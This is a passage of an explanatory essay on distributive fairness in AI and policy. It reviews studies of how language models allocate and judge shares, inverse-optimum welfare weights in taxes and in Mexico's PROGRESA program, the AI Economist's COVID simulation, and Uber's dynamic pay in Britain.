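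This fault is separate from indifference to inequality and needs a different remedy. If a designer told Grok-4 to give equality more weight, the model would still assign too much of the remaining work to the wrong members. With real workers, relying on résumés would also deny people with weak ones the chance to show what they can do.

Shi and colleagues next asked nine of the models to explain each choice in a single short sentence. They report that the models became more utilitarian when they reasoned less. Inequality rose in eight of the nine, but return rose in only five. It is hard to say that Hunyuan-TurboS put productivity first, because its return fell from 69 to 47 while its Gini coefficient rose from 0.55 to 0.74. A company that shortens a model's reasoning to save money could end up with a less equal allocation and less output.

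Ten of the models also received versions of the instructions with added pressure. In one version, the mayor had to be fair or risk dismissal. In another, fairness would strengthen the mayor's position. Two milder versions used appeals to justice or to the team's values.

| Added to the instructions | Average change in fairness | Average change in return |
|---|---|---|
| Threat of dismissal | +0.08 | −6.3 |
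| Promise of a stronger position | +0.08 | −7.3 |
| Appeal to justice | +0.03 | −2.7 |
| Appeal to the team's values | +0.02 | −1.0 |

Shi and colleagues infer that models, like people, respond more to concrete consequences than to moral arguments. But the threat and the promise both began with a direct order, "You must be fair", and the moral appeals did not. The order alone might explain the difference. To find out, the researchers would need to give the order without a threat or promise.

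Individual models differed widely from these averages. Under the threat, Claude Sonnet 4's fairness rose by 0.23 and its return fell by 18. DeepSeek-V3 improved on both measures when promised a stronger position. It could not have done so if it had already been getting the most output possible at its level of fairness, which is further evidence that the original allocations were partly mistakes.

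### Dividing goods among three people

*Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (Hosseini and Khanna, 2025) compared four models' answers with people's answers to ten small problems from a 2007 questionnaire. Each model answered each problem 100 times. In one problem, a planner has three goods and 5 units of money to divide among three people, who value the goods as follows.

| | Good A | Good B | Good C |
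|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 45 | 30 | 25 |
| Second person | 35 | 40 | 25 |
| Third person | 50 | 5 | 45 |

Suppose the planner gives A to the first person, B to the second and C to the third. If the second person also gets the 5, everyone has 45, but the third person would rather have A, which is worth 50 to them. If the third person gets the 5 instead, the values are 45, 40 and 50, and nobody would rather have another person's share. Economists call such an allocation envy-free. The highest total, 140, requires giving the third person both A and C, which leaves the first person with no goods.

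Of the people who answered, 55.1 percent chose the equal allocation and 12.7 percent chose the envy-free one. The equal allocation lowers the total by 5 from a possible 140, a price of fairness of just under 4 percent. GPT-4o proposed the equal allocation in 8 percent of its answers and Gemini 1.5 Pro in 2 percent. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B never proposed it.

In another problem, which involved no money, 32.6 percent of people chose the equal allocation. GPT-4o chose it once in 100 answers, and the other models never did. Hosseini and Khanna then changed two of the problems to make every other allocation much more unequal, but the models still ignored the equal one.

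The gap between people and models does not prove that the people were right. In nine of the ten problems, the equal allocation is wasteful, because the planner could make someone better off without hurting anyone. For instance, in a two-person problem that Hosseini and Khanna wrote themselves, one option gives both people 35, while another gives them 45 and 40. A planner that refuses the first option may be avoiding waste. Avoiding waste cannot explain refusing the equal allocation in the problem with the 5 units of money, where that allocation wastes nothing.

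The models may also have failed to find the equal allocation. Their explanations show that they often gave out the goods one by one to people who valued them highly. Giving each of the three goods above to whoever values it most sends A and C to the third person and B to the second, which produces the highest total. A model can therefore appear to be maximizing the total when it is only following this easy procedure. The explanations also contained errors, such as comparing values incorrectly, and the answers changed when the researchers listed the goods or people in a different order.

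Another test supports this explanation. When Hosseini and Khanna told the models that they cared about minimizing inequality, GPT-4o produced a suitable allocation only about 17 percent of the time, and the others did much worse. If a model fails to equalize even when its instructions favor equality, its failure to do so under other instructions is weak evidence about its preferences.

### Choosing from a menu

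Hosseini and Khanna then gave the models four or five finished allocations, the ones people had proposed most often, and asked which was fairest.

GPT-4o now chose the equal allocation more than 60 percent of the time in each of five problems. In the problem where GPT-4o had proposed equality once in 100 answers and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had never proposed it, both models chose it more than 80 percent of the time. Much of their apparent tolerance of inequality disappeared once they no longer had to work out the allocation themselves.

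The other two models rarely chose equal allocations. Gemini 1.5 Pro did so in less than 2 percent of its answers and Llama 3 70B in less than 1 percent. In every problem, Gemini's most common choice was the allocation with the highest total. The models can't have avoided the equal allocation because it was hard to find, since it was one of the listed options, but they might have misread the values.

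A designer could use this result by having ordinary software list the possible allocations and a language model choose among them. Three goods can go to three people in only 27 ways, not counting the ways to divide money. But whoever writes the list then has a lot of influence. If the list omits the equal allocation, the model can't choose it, and when Hosseini and Khanna told the models how many people had chosen each option, the models favored different options.

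### Judging a share instead of making one

All four of those models date from 2024 or earlier. *Fair Like Us?* (Han, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) tested newer ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Terra, but asked them to judge an allocation as one of its recipients. Each model played one of four pirates dividing ten items. In one question, the pirate values the whole treasure at 236 and receives a trophy and a jacket worth 73 in total. The model has to say whether this share is acceptable.

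The share is proportional because it is worth at least 59, a quarter of the total value of 236. It may not be envy-free, because this pirate could value another pirate's share more highly, for example at 80. The researchers used allocations that met different standards and asked each model the same questions that 150 people had already answered.

The models were stricter than the people about which shares to accept. The figures below show how often each accepted shares that were proportional or met one of two looser standards.

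| | Saw only their own share | Saw everyone's shares |
|---|---|---|
| People | 80% | 86% |
| Phi-4-14B | 36% | 69% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 33% | 14% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34% | 19% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 33% | 19% |

The three more advanced models were less likely to accept their own share when they were shown the others, often because they preferred one of those. Most models accepted envy-free allocations more often than people did.

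Newer and larger models didn't match people's answers more closely. GPT-5.6-Terra gave the same answer as the corresponding person 61 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent for the much smaller Phi-4-14B. Training on the human answers helped little. Phi-4-14B mostly learned to give the most common answer, so it did not reproduce the disagreement among people.

Han and colleagues also told participants what each pirate's share was worth to its owner, then offered them a swap. When a swap would benefit both sides, every model accepted it more than 80 percent of the time, and people less than half the time. A substantial fraction of people also made swaps that helped the other pirate but left themselves worse off, which most of the models never did.

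The question largely determined which standard the models used. Han and colleagues had another language model classify the written reasoning of three of the models. When the models saw only their own share, they usually checked whether it was worth a quarter of the total. When they were offered a swap and the allocation was not already envy-free, they mostly considered their own gain. An agency that asks "Is this acceptable?" may therefore get a different standard of fairness than one that asks "Would you trade?", even if neither meant to choose a standard.

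### Why allocating and judging can diverge

Models rarely propose equal allocations but apply strict standards when they judge a share, partly because avoiding envy and reducing inequality are different goals. In the problem with three goods, the allocation worth 45, 40 and 50 is free of envy but unequal, while the one worth 45 each is equal but leaves the third person envious. Hosseini and Khanna's models also preferred envy-free allocations to equal ones, so the two sets of results are more consistent than they first appear.

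Judging an allocation is also easier than producing one. When ten items are divided among four people, a model can check one person's share by comparing it with a quarter of the total or with the other three shares. To produce the division, it has to search more than a million possible allocations. A model might therefore propose the allocation with the highest total in the three-good problem, but reject the first person's share if asked to judge it.

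The roles also differ. A pirate, unlike a planner, has something to gain, so its refusal may reflect self-interest as much as a view about fairness. The two studies also used different problems and mostly different models, so comparing them can't show how much each of these causes contributes. To find out, researchers would have to ask the same model to divide the goods, judge the result as an outsider, and judge it again as each recipient.

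When items can't be split, an envy-free allocation often doesn't exist unless some items go unused. A model that insists on an envy-free allocation when negotiating for a person could therefore turn down a deal the person would have accepted.

### Exchange rates between people

If a planner's choices are consistent, we can use them to calculate how much it values a gain for one person relative to a gain for another. Hosseini and Khanna's two-person problem includes options worth (80, 40) and (45, 65). Moving from the first to the second costs the first person 35 and gives the second person 25. A planner that adds up weighted gains and makes this move must count a unit for the second person at least 1.4 times as much as a unit for the first. If it refuses the move, 1.4 is the upper limit. With more such choices, researchers can narrow the range to a single exchange rate, the ratio of the two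 people's welfare weights.

The same method could show whether a model values people differently because of who they are. Researchers would describe the recipients by age or nationality, for example, then swap the descriptions and see whether the exchange rate changes. Unlike the formulas in earlier sections, a language model may give different weights to people in the same position.

Such a rate describes the model only if it stays roughly the same when the question changes form. In the equal-allocation problem, GPT-4o would seem to give equality almost no weight when it proposes its own allocation but a great deal when it chooses from a menu, so neither rate alone would predict what it does in a new task.

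Sensitivity to order can create a false exchange rate too. Suppose a model always picks whichever option comes first, and researchers reverse the order half the time. The model will choose each option 50 percent of the time. If the options are saving one person in one country and ten in another, someone who looks only at the average will conclude that the model values one life in the first country as much as ten in the second. Researchers can catch this by checking whether the model still chooses the same option when they reverse the order.

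A rate of exchange between fairness and output also makes sense only if the planner gives up some of one to get more of the other. When DeepSeek-V3's instructions changed, its allocation became both fairer and more productive, so comparing its two allocations doesn't show how much output it would give up for fairness.

### Google DeepMind's evaluation of economic policies

AI systems can also influence distribution by grading policies that people then choose among. Google DeepMind's paper *Economic Policy for AGI* compares 24 policies using multiple agents and scenarios that range from mild disruption to an economy with almost no human labor. Its stated aims include protecting consumers' welfare and spreading the gains from technology widely, but the second aim affects the ranking only if it is part of the scoring.

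Two Google DeepMind economists, Julian Jacobs and Alex Imas, wrote an essay that is also called *Economic Policy for AGI*. It evaluates eleven policies under four headings:

- agency and democratic empowerment
- welfare and resilience
- feasibility and implementation
- durability across scenarios

Distribution has no heading of its own. It could still count under the first two, welfare and agency, since a policy that leaves many people poor would probably do badly on both. But "welfare" could mean average consumption, which ignores distribution. The essay and the paper cover different numbers of policies, so the agents may have used other criteria.

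Someone could test whether inequality counts in its own right in the evaluation by giving the agents two versions of a policy that differ only in who gets the income and comparing the scores.

The paper recommends a "least regret" strategy, but which policy has the least regret also depends on what the evaluation measures. In decision theory, a policy's regret in a scenario is how far it falls short of the best available policy there, and the usual rule is to choose the policy whose largest regret is smallest. Suppose policy A leads to incomes of (80, 40) under mild disruption and (110, 10) under severe disruption, while policy B leads to (60, 50) and (65, 45). If the evaluation measures total income, A is best in both scenarios and so has no regret, while B falls short by 10 each time. If it measures the lowest income instead, B has no regret, and A falls short by 10 in the mild scenario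 and 35 in the severe one.

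## Checking what a finished system values

Suppose an agency uses a system to decide who gets a benefit, and the documents state only that the system maximizes a total. They may not specify whether the total is in money or wellbeing, whom it includes or how many years it covers. An auditor can still learn a lot from what the system chooses:

1. Choose a baseline, such as the previous rules, and list who gains and who loses compared with it.
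2. Compare the whole distribution of outcomes with the baseline before calculating any single index of inequality.
3. Repeat the comparison with another unit, another population and another time horizon.
4. Find the welfare weights that would make the system's choices the best available.
5. Look for a feasible alternative with less inequality and a total at least as high. If there is one, nobody can defend the extra inequality as the price of a higher total.

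Who counts as a loser can depend on the baseline. If a system produces incomes of (60, 30), the richer person has lost 30 compared with (90, 10) but gained 20 compared with (40, 40).

### Comparing whole distributions

A Lorenz curve shows what share of total income goes to the poorest 10 percent of people, the poorest 20 percent, and so on. If everyone has the same income, the curve is a straight diagonal line. The more unequal the incomes, the further the curve falls below the diagonal. The Gini coefficient is the area between the diagonal and the curve, divided by the area under the diagonal.

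Suppose three systems each divide 100 among four people.

| System | Incomes | Share of the poorest person | Share of the poorest two | Share of the poorest three | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10, 20, 30, 40 | 10% | 30% | 60% | 0.25 |
| B | 15, 15, 25, 45 | 15% | 30% | 55% | 0.25 |
| C | 15, 20, 30, 35 | 15% | 35% | 65% | 0.175 |

The curve for C is never below the other two. Atkinson proved in 1970 that when this is true and the totals are equal, any planner that adds up the same inequality-averse function for everyone will prefer C. The auditor can therefore call C better for equality without choosing ε.

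The curves for A and B cross. Their Gini coefficients are equal, but B gives more to the poorest and the richest person and less to the two in the middle. An isoelastic planner prefers A if ε is below about 0.3 and B if it is higher. An auditor who reported only the Gini coefficient would miss that the planner's choice depends on ε.

When totals differ, the auditor can compare running sums of money, from the poorest person up, instead of shares. Under (90, 10), the poorer person has 10 and the two together have 100. Under (60, 30), the sums are 30 and 90. The second option gives the poorer person more but has a smaller total, so the choice depends on the welfare weights.

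### Working backward from a tax schedule

Economists usually start with welfare weights and calculate the best tax. The inverse-optimum method starts with an existing tax and calculates the weights that would make it the best one. Bourguignon and Spadaro (2008), in *Tax-Benefit Revealed Social Preferences*, applied it to France. We can do the same with the Saez formula by solving it for G, the average weight on people who earn more than a given income:

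G = 1 − a × e × t / (1 − t)

Here t is the marginal tax rate at that income. In the earlier example, t was 49 percent, a was 2.5 and the elasticity, e, was 0.25, so G is 0.4. A government that considered this rate best would value a dollar for those high earners as much as 40 cents for the average person.

If e is 0.5 instead, the same tax rate gives a G of −0.2. A negative weight seems to mean the government wants to make high earners worse off. It also means the rate is above the one that raises the most revenue, so a lower rate would help high earners and leave more money for everyone else. Bourguignon and Spadaro found negative weights on the richest French taxpayers under some plausible assumptions about how strongly people's work responds to taxes. Bastani and Lundberg (2017), in *Political preferences for redistribution in Sweden*, found them for top earners in every year from 1971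 to 2012. Hostility to the rich is one explanation, but governments may also have underestimated how strongly people respond to taxes, or economists may have overestimated it.

In *Measuring economic efficiency using inverse-optimum weights*, Hendren (2020) used 2012 US tax returns to calculate what it costs the government to make a person at each income level one dollar better off. For low earners, the cost is about $1.15, because some people change how much they earn to get a larger tax credit. For top earners, it is about $0.65, because lower tax rates lead them to earn more, and they pay tax on the extra income.

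If the government took one dollar from a low earner, it would therefore save $1.15, enough to give top earners about $1.77 (1.15 ÷ 0.65). A government that considers the current taxes best must count the low earner's dollar 1.77 times as much as the top earner's. If the top earner has ten times the income, this corresponds to an ε of about 0.25, far below the 1.3 in the British guidance.

Hendren mainly uses these figures as the cost of redistributing through taxes, which gives an auditor a benchmark. If a system gives up $3 of benefits to top earners for each extra dollar that low earners receive, the tax system could have done the same for $1.77. If the system rejects an option that would give up only $1.50, it misses a cheaper way to redistribute than taxes. The benchmark applies to small changes and, like the other arguments for using taxes, matters only if the government would actually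 change taxes.

More recently, Le Grand, Ragot and Rodrigues (2025) inferred weights jointly from public debt and taxes on capital, labor and consumption. They found that the French welfare function is more egalitarian than the American one. But it is unclear how much authority such weights should have. *Positive and Normative Judgments Implicit in U.S. Tax Policy* applied the inverse-optimum method to US taxes from 1979 to 2010 and concluded that the results either undermine the method as a guide to what governments should do or challenge assumptions economists routinely make.

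### Separating favoritism from larger gains

A program may prioritize one group because it gives that group's welfare more weight, or because the group gains more from help. In *What Do Policies Value?*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025) developed a way to distinguish these two reasons and tested it on PROGRESA, a Mexican program that began in 1997. PROGRESA paid poor households an average of 197 pesos a month, about $20 at the time, on condition that they attended medical checkups or sent their children to school. Within poor communities, officials ranked households by a poverty score.

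The government had introduced the program at random in 320 of 506 villages in 1998 and in the other 186 in 2000. Björkegren and colleagues used the difference to estimate how much each kind of household gained in three respects: consumption per person, young children's sick days, and older children's missed school days. They then looked for the values that best reproduced the official ranking of 7,767 households, using this score:

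household's welfare weight × (value of each outcome × predicted effect, added up, + a fixed value for receiving the transfer)

Suppose the transfer would raise one household's consumption by 30 pesos and another's by 10. If only consumption counts and the two households rank equally, the second must have three times the weight of the first. If the first ranks higher, the weights could still be equal.

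With several outcomes, the method needs some household characteristics that change the effects of the transfer but not the household's weight. Björkegren and colleagues assumed this was true of the detailed mix of ages and sexes in a household, such as the number of women aged 20 to 34. If two households differ only in this mix, any difference in their ranking must come from the predicted effects, so comparing them shows how much each outcome counts. If two households have the same predicted gains but different incomes, the difference in their ranking shows how much income affects a household's weight.

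| Characteristic | Priority in the ranking | Implied welfare weight |
|---|---|---|
| Indigenous | +0.61 | −0.17 |
| Income (logarithm) | −0.24 | −0.19 |
| Each additional household member | +0.12 | +0.10 |
| Each year of the household head's age | −0.02 | −0.02 |
| Household head finished middle school | −1.01 | −0.73 |

The figures are logarithms, so −0.17 means a weight about 16 percent lower and −0.73 means a weight about half as large. Indigenous households ranked much higher than others, but they also gained much more, particularly in consumption. Once the method accounts for those gains, their implied weight is slightly below that of other households.

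Larger gains explain much of the priority given to indigenous households, but it is less certain that the implied weight on these households is negative. The weight was positive in two of the checks, one that valued consumption in pesos instead of logarithms and one that used only whether a household was eligible. In both, it was still small compared with the households' priority in the ranking.

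The income figure means that a household with twice the income has a weight about 12 percent lower. That difference understates how much the ranking favored the poor, because the logarithm of consumption already rises more with an extra peso when a household consumes less.

On average, the fixed value of receiving the transfer accounted for 55 percent of the implied benefit, the effect on consumption for 45 percent, and the effects on health and schooling for less than 1 percent. Official documents had named children's health and education among the goals. But households decide how to spend the money, so the method measures only how much more or less weight the ranking gave an outcome than the households did. The average effect on missed school days was also close to zero, so schooling could add little to the implied benefit.

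Björkegren and colleagues also surveyed 429 Mexican residents in 2023 and calculated the ranking that would follow from their answers. It gave more priority to low incomes than the official ranking did, and all three predicted averages improved slightly: consumption rose by about 1.4 percent, missed school days fell from 0.169 to 0.162 per child each month, and sick days fell from 0.645 to 0.634. But the new ranking gave less priority to large households and to those whose head had little schooling, so someone who cared especially about these households could still prefer the official ranking.

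Choosing a single outcome would have changed the ranking far more. A planner that cared only about school attendance would have put richer households first, because their children's attendance improved more.

In a later summary, *The hidden values in government policy decisions*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) suggest that outside groups could audit a proposed policy without the government's permission. These groups would still need good estimates of who gains from the policy, which usually require a trial.

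### When a mistake looks like a value

Working backward requires the assumption that whoever made the choices was choosing well. Trott, Srinivasa and colleagues (2021), in *Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design*, relied on it when they extended the AI Economist to the COVID-19 pandemic. In their simulation, the 50 US states and Washington, D.C. each choose how strictly to limit activity, and the federal government chooses how much money to send people. Each government maximizes

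α × health + (1 − α) × economy

The health index falls with deaths, and the economic index rises with output. The strictest possible policy scores 1 for health and 0 for the economy, and the loosest scores the reverse. Trott and colleagues did not ask officials for α, the priority on health. They simulated each state's actual policy in 2020, drew a curve of possible outcomes through the result, and chose the α that made the actual outcome the best point on that curve. The formula for the curve was

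economy = (1 − health)^x

with x set so that the curve passed through the actual outcome.

If a state scores 0.5 for health and 0.7 for the economy, x is about 0.51. At that point, a small gain in health lowers the economic index by 0.72 times as much. The actual outcome is best if health counts 0.72 times as much as the economy, so α is 0.42.

Suppose officials had made an avoidable mistake that lowered the health score to 0.4 and left the economy at 0.7. The method would draw a new curve through this worse outcome, and α would rise to 0.45. The officials would seem to care more about health because they had protected it less well. With a health score of 0.2, no value of α would make the outcome the best, because one of the two extreme policies would always score higher.

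The study's results also cast doubt on the assumption that the actual policies were the best ones for the governments' inferred priorities. Trott and colleagues used those priorities to train AI policies, which scored higher than the actual ones for the federal government and for 33 of the 51 state-level governments. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the officials, because the simulation used data from all of 2020, which nobody had in March of that year.

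An error in α could have a large effect. With the inferred priorities, the AI policies paid out about $35 billion in federal subsidies, compared with $630 billion in reality. When Trott and colleagues quadrupled the federal government's ratio of health to economic priority, the subsidies rose to $4.4 trillion. They recommend that anyone using such a system for real policy specify the priorities first rather than infer them afterwards.

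None of these priorities concerns inequality. The simulation treats everyone within a state alike. The economic index gives a loss more weight when output is already low, but it applies this weighting to the total output of a state or the nation. Like a climate model with one representative person, it therefore ignores how that output is distributed among people.

### When several objectives fit

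Even when a planner makes no mistakes, its choices may fit more than one objective. Suppose it chooses incomes of (60, 30) over (90, 10) and (40, 40). An isoelastic planner with any ε between about 0.3 and 2 would do that, and so would a planner that maximizes total income with a minimum of 25 per person. Adding (66, 25) as a fourth option would distinguish them, because only the planner with the minimum would switch to it. The auditor would still need to observe more choices to narrow down ε.

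An auditor can easily test a program on new choices, but for a government can study only the choices it has already made.

Missing information causes a similar problem. If officials favored households that seemed needy in ways the data do not record, and those households also spent more of the transfer on food, someone using the method could conclude that the officials valued food consumption.

### Uber's dynamic pay

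Uber used to set British fares by time and distance and keep a fixed share, first 20 and later 25 percent. In February 2023, it began introducing dynamic pricing, under which an algorithm sets the passenger's fare and the driver's pay separately for each trip. Uber has disclosed only some of the factors involved, such as location and time of day.

In *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (2025), Binns, Stein and colleagues studied the effects with Worker Info Exchange, a nonprofit that represents gig workers. They used data protection law to obtain Uber's records of 1.5 million trips by 258 drivers between 2016 and 2024. The old pricing is the baseline.

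| Average pay per hour, adjusted for inflation | Year before | Year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting all time available for work | £22.20 | £19.06 | −14% |
| Counting only time driving to or carrying passengers | £37.01 | £35.91 | −3% |

These figures are before drivers' costs, such as fuel and insurance. Britain's Supreme Court upheld the first definition of working time in 2021, but Uber pays only for time under the second. The fall is much larger under the first definition because drivers' waiting time grew. In most months since 2023, they spent more time waiting than driving passengers.

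The measured change in pay depends on which drivers are included as well as on the unit. Among the 114 drivers who worked throughout both years, average pay fell from £18.52 to £17.07 per hour. Binns and colleagues call this a larger fall than the one for all drivers, which makes sense only if the £18.52 and £17.07 figures are not adjusted for inflation. Of these drivers, 93 earned less per hour than before and 21 earned more.

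Binns and colleagues conclude that inequality between drivers increased, because the groups of 93 and 21 drivers had similar pay before the change and different pay afterwards. Sorting drivers by whether their pay rose or fell makes some divergence inevitable. The similar starting pay makes the conclusion more plausible, but comparing the Lorenz curves for all 114 drivers in each year would test it directly. The gap also narrowed somewhat toward the end of 2024, so the result may depend on how long a period is studied.

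Drivers also found their pay harder to predict. A statistical model trained on trips from 2021 predicted pay in 2022 well, but one trained on 2022 trips predicted pay in 2023 far worse than guessing the average would have. A model trained on 2023 trips again worked well for 2024, so drivers may be able to learn the new patterns if Uber keeps them stable.

Uber's share of the fare averaged 25 percent both before and after the change, but the median rose from 25 to 29 percent. On some trips Uber kept more than half the fare, and on others it paid the driver more than the passenger paid. When the University of Oxford (2025) announced the study, it said Uber's commission had risen from around 25 to 29 percent, without saying in that sentence that this was the median.

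Because Uber took a larger share of higher fares, it could earn more even with the same average percentage cut. Suppose one passenger pays £10 and another £30. If Uber keeps 25 percent of each fare, it gets £10. If it keeps 10 percent of the first and 40 percent of the second, the average is still 25 percent, but Uber gets £13. In the real data, Uber's revenue after paying drivers rose 38 percent, from £8.47 per hour of driving (January 2020 to February 2022) to £11.70 (March 2023 to October 2024). Binns and colleagues do not mention adjusting these figures for inflation, so general price rises may explain part of the increase.

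Before the study came out, the press reported that Uber kept as much as 47 percent of some fares. An Uber spokesman responded that this was "not the case when averaged out over the week" and that the company's share had been stable for many years. The unchanged average supports the claim of stability, but it does not show how much of passengers' total spending Uber keeps. Uber also calculates its share differently, subtracting passenger discounts and fees it pays to others. It now shows drivers a weekly average but not the share for each trip.

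Drivers' advocates make stronger claims than the study supports. According to TaxiPoint, a trade publication, Worker Info Exchange estimates that British Uber drivers lost $1.6 billion in a year. That estimate assumes Uber's share rose from 20 to 30 percent, as it did worldwide, but Uber was already taking 25 percent in Britain before dynamic pricing. The TUC, Britain's trade union federation, cites the study as evidence that dynamic pay reduces earnings and increases inequality. Binns and colleagues write that they cannot isolate the effect of dynamic pricing on pay, because passenger demand and the number of drivers may have changed at the same time. Their 258 volunteers, out of about 100,000 British drivers, may also have had more problems with Uber than most.

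The data do not reveal the algorithm's welfare weights, because they do not show which other prices Uber could have charged or how passengers and drivers would have responded to them. An algorithm that maximized either Uber's profit or the number of completed trips might produce these results.

An auditor could still test an alternative. In the example with two fares, Uber could keep 32.5 percent of each and still get £13, leaving drivers the same £27 in total. The driver on the £10 trip would get £6.75 instead of £9, and the driver on the £30 trip would get £20.25 instead of £18. Whether this made hourly pay more equal would depend on how long the trips took and who drove them. Drivers might also refuse short trips that paid less, which would reduce the total. Uber could measure both effects by using a uniform share in some cities for a few months and comparing the total and the distribution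 of hourly pay with those in similar cities.
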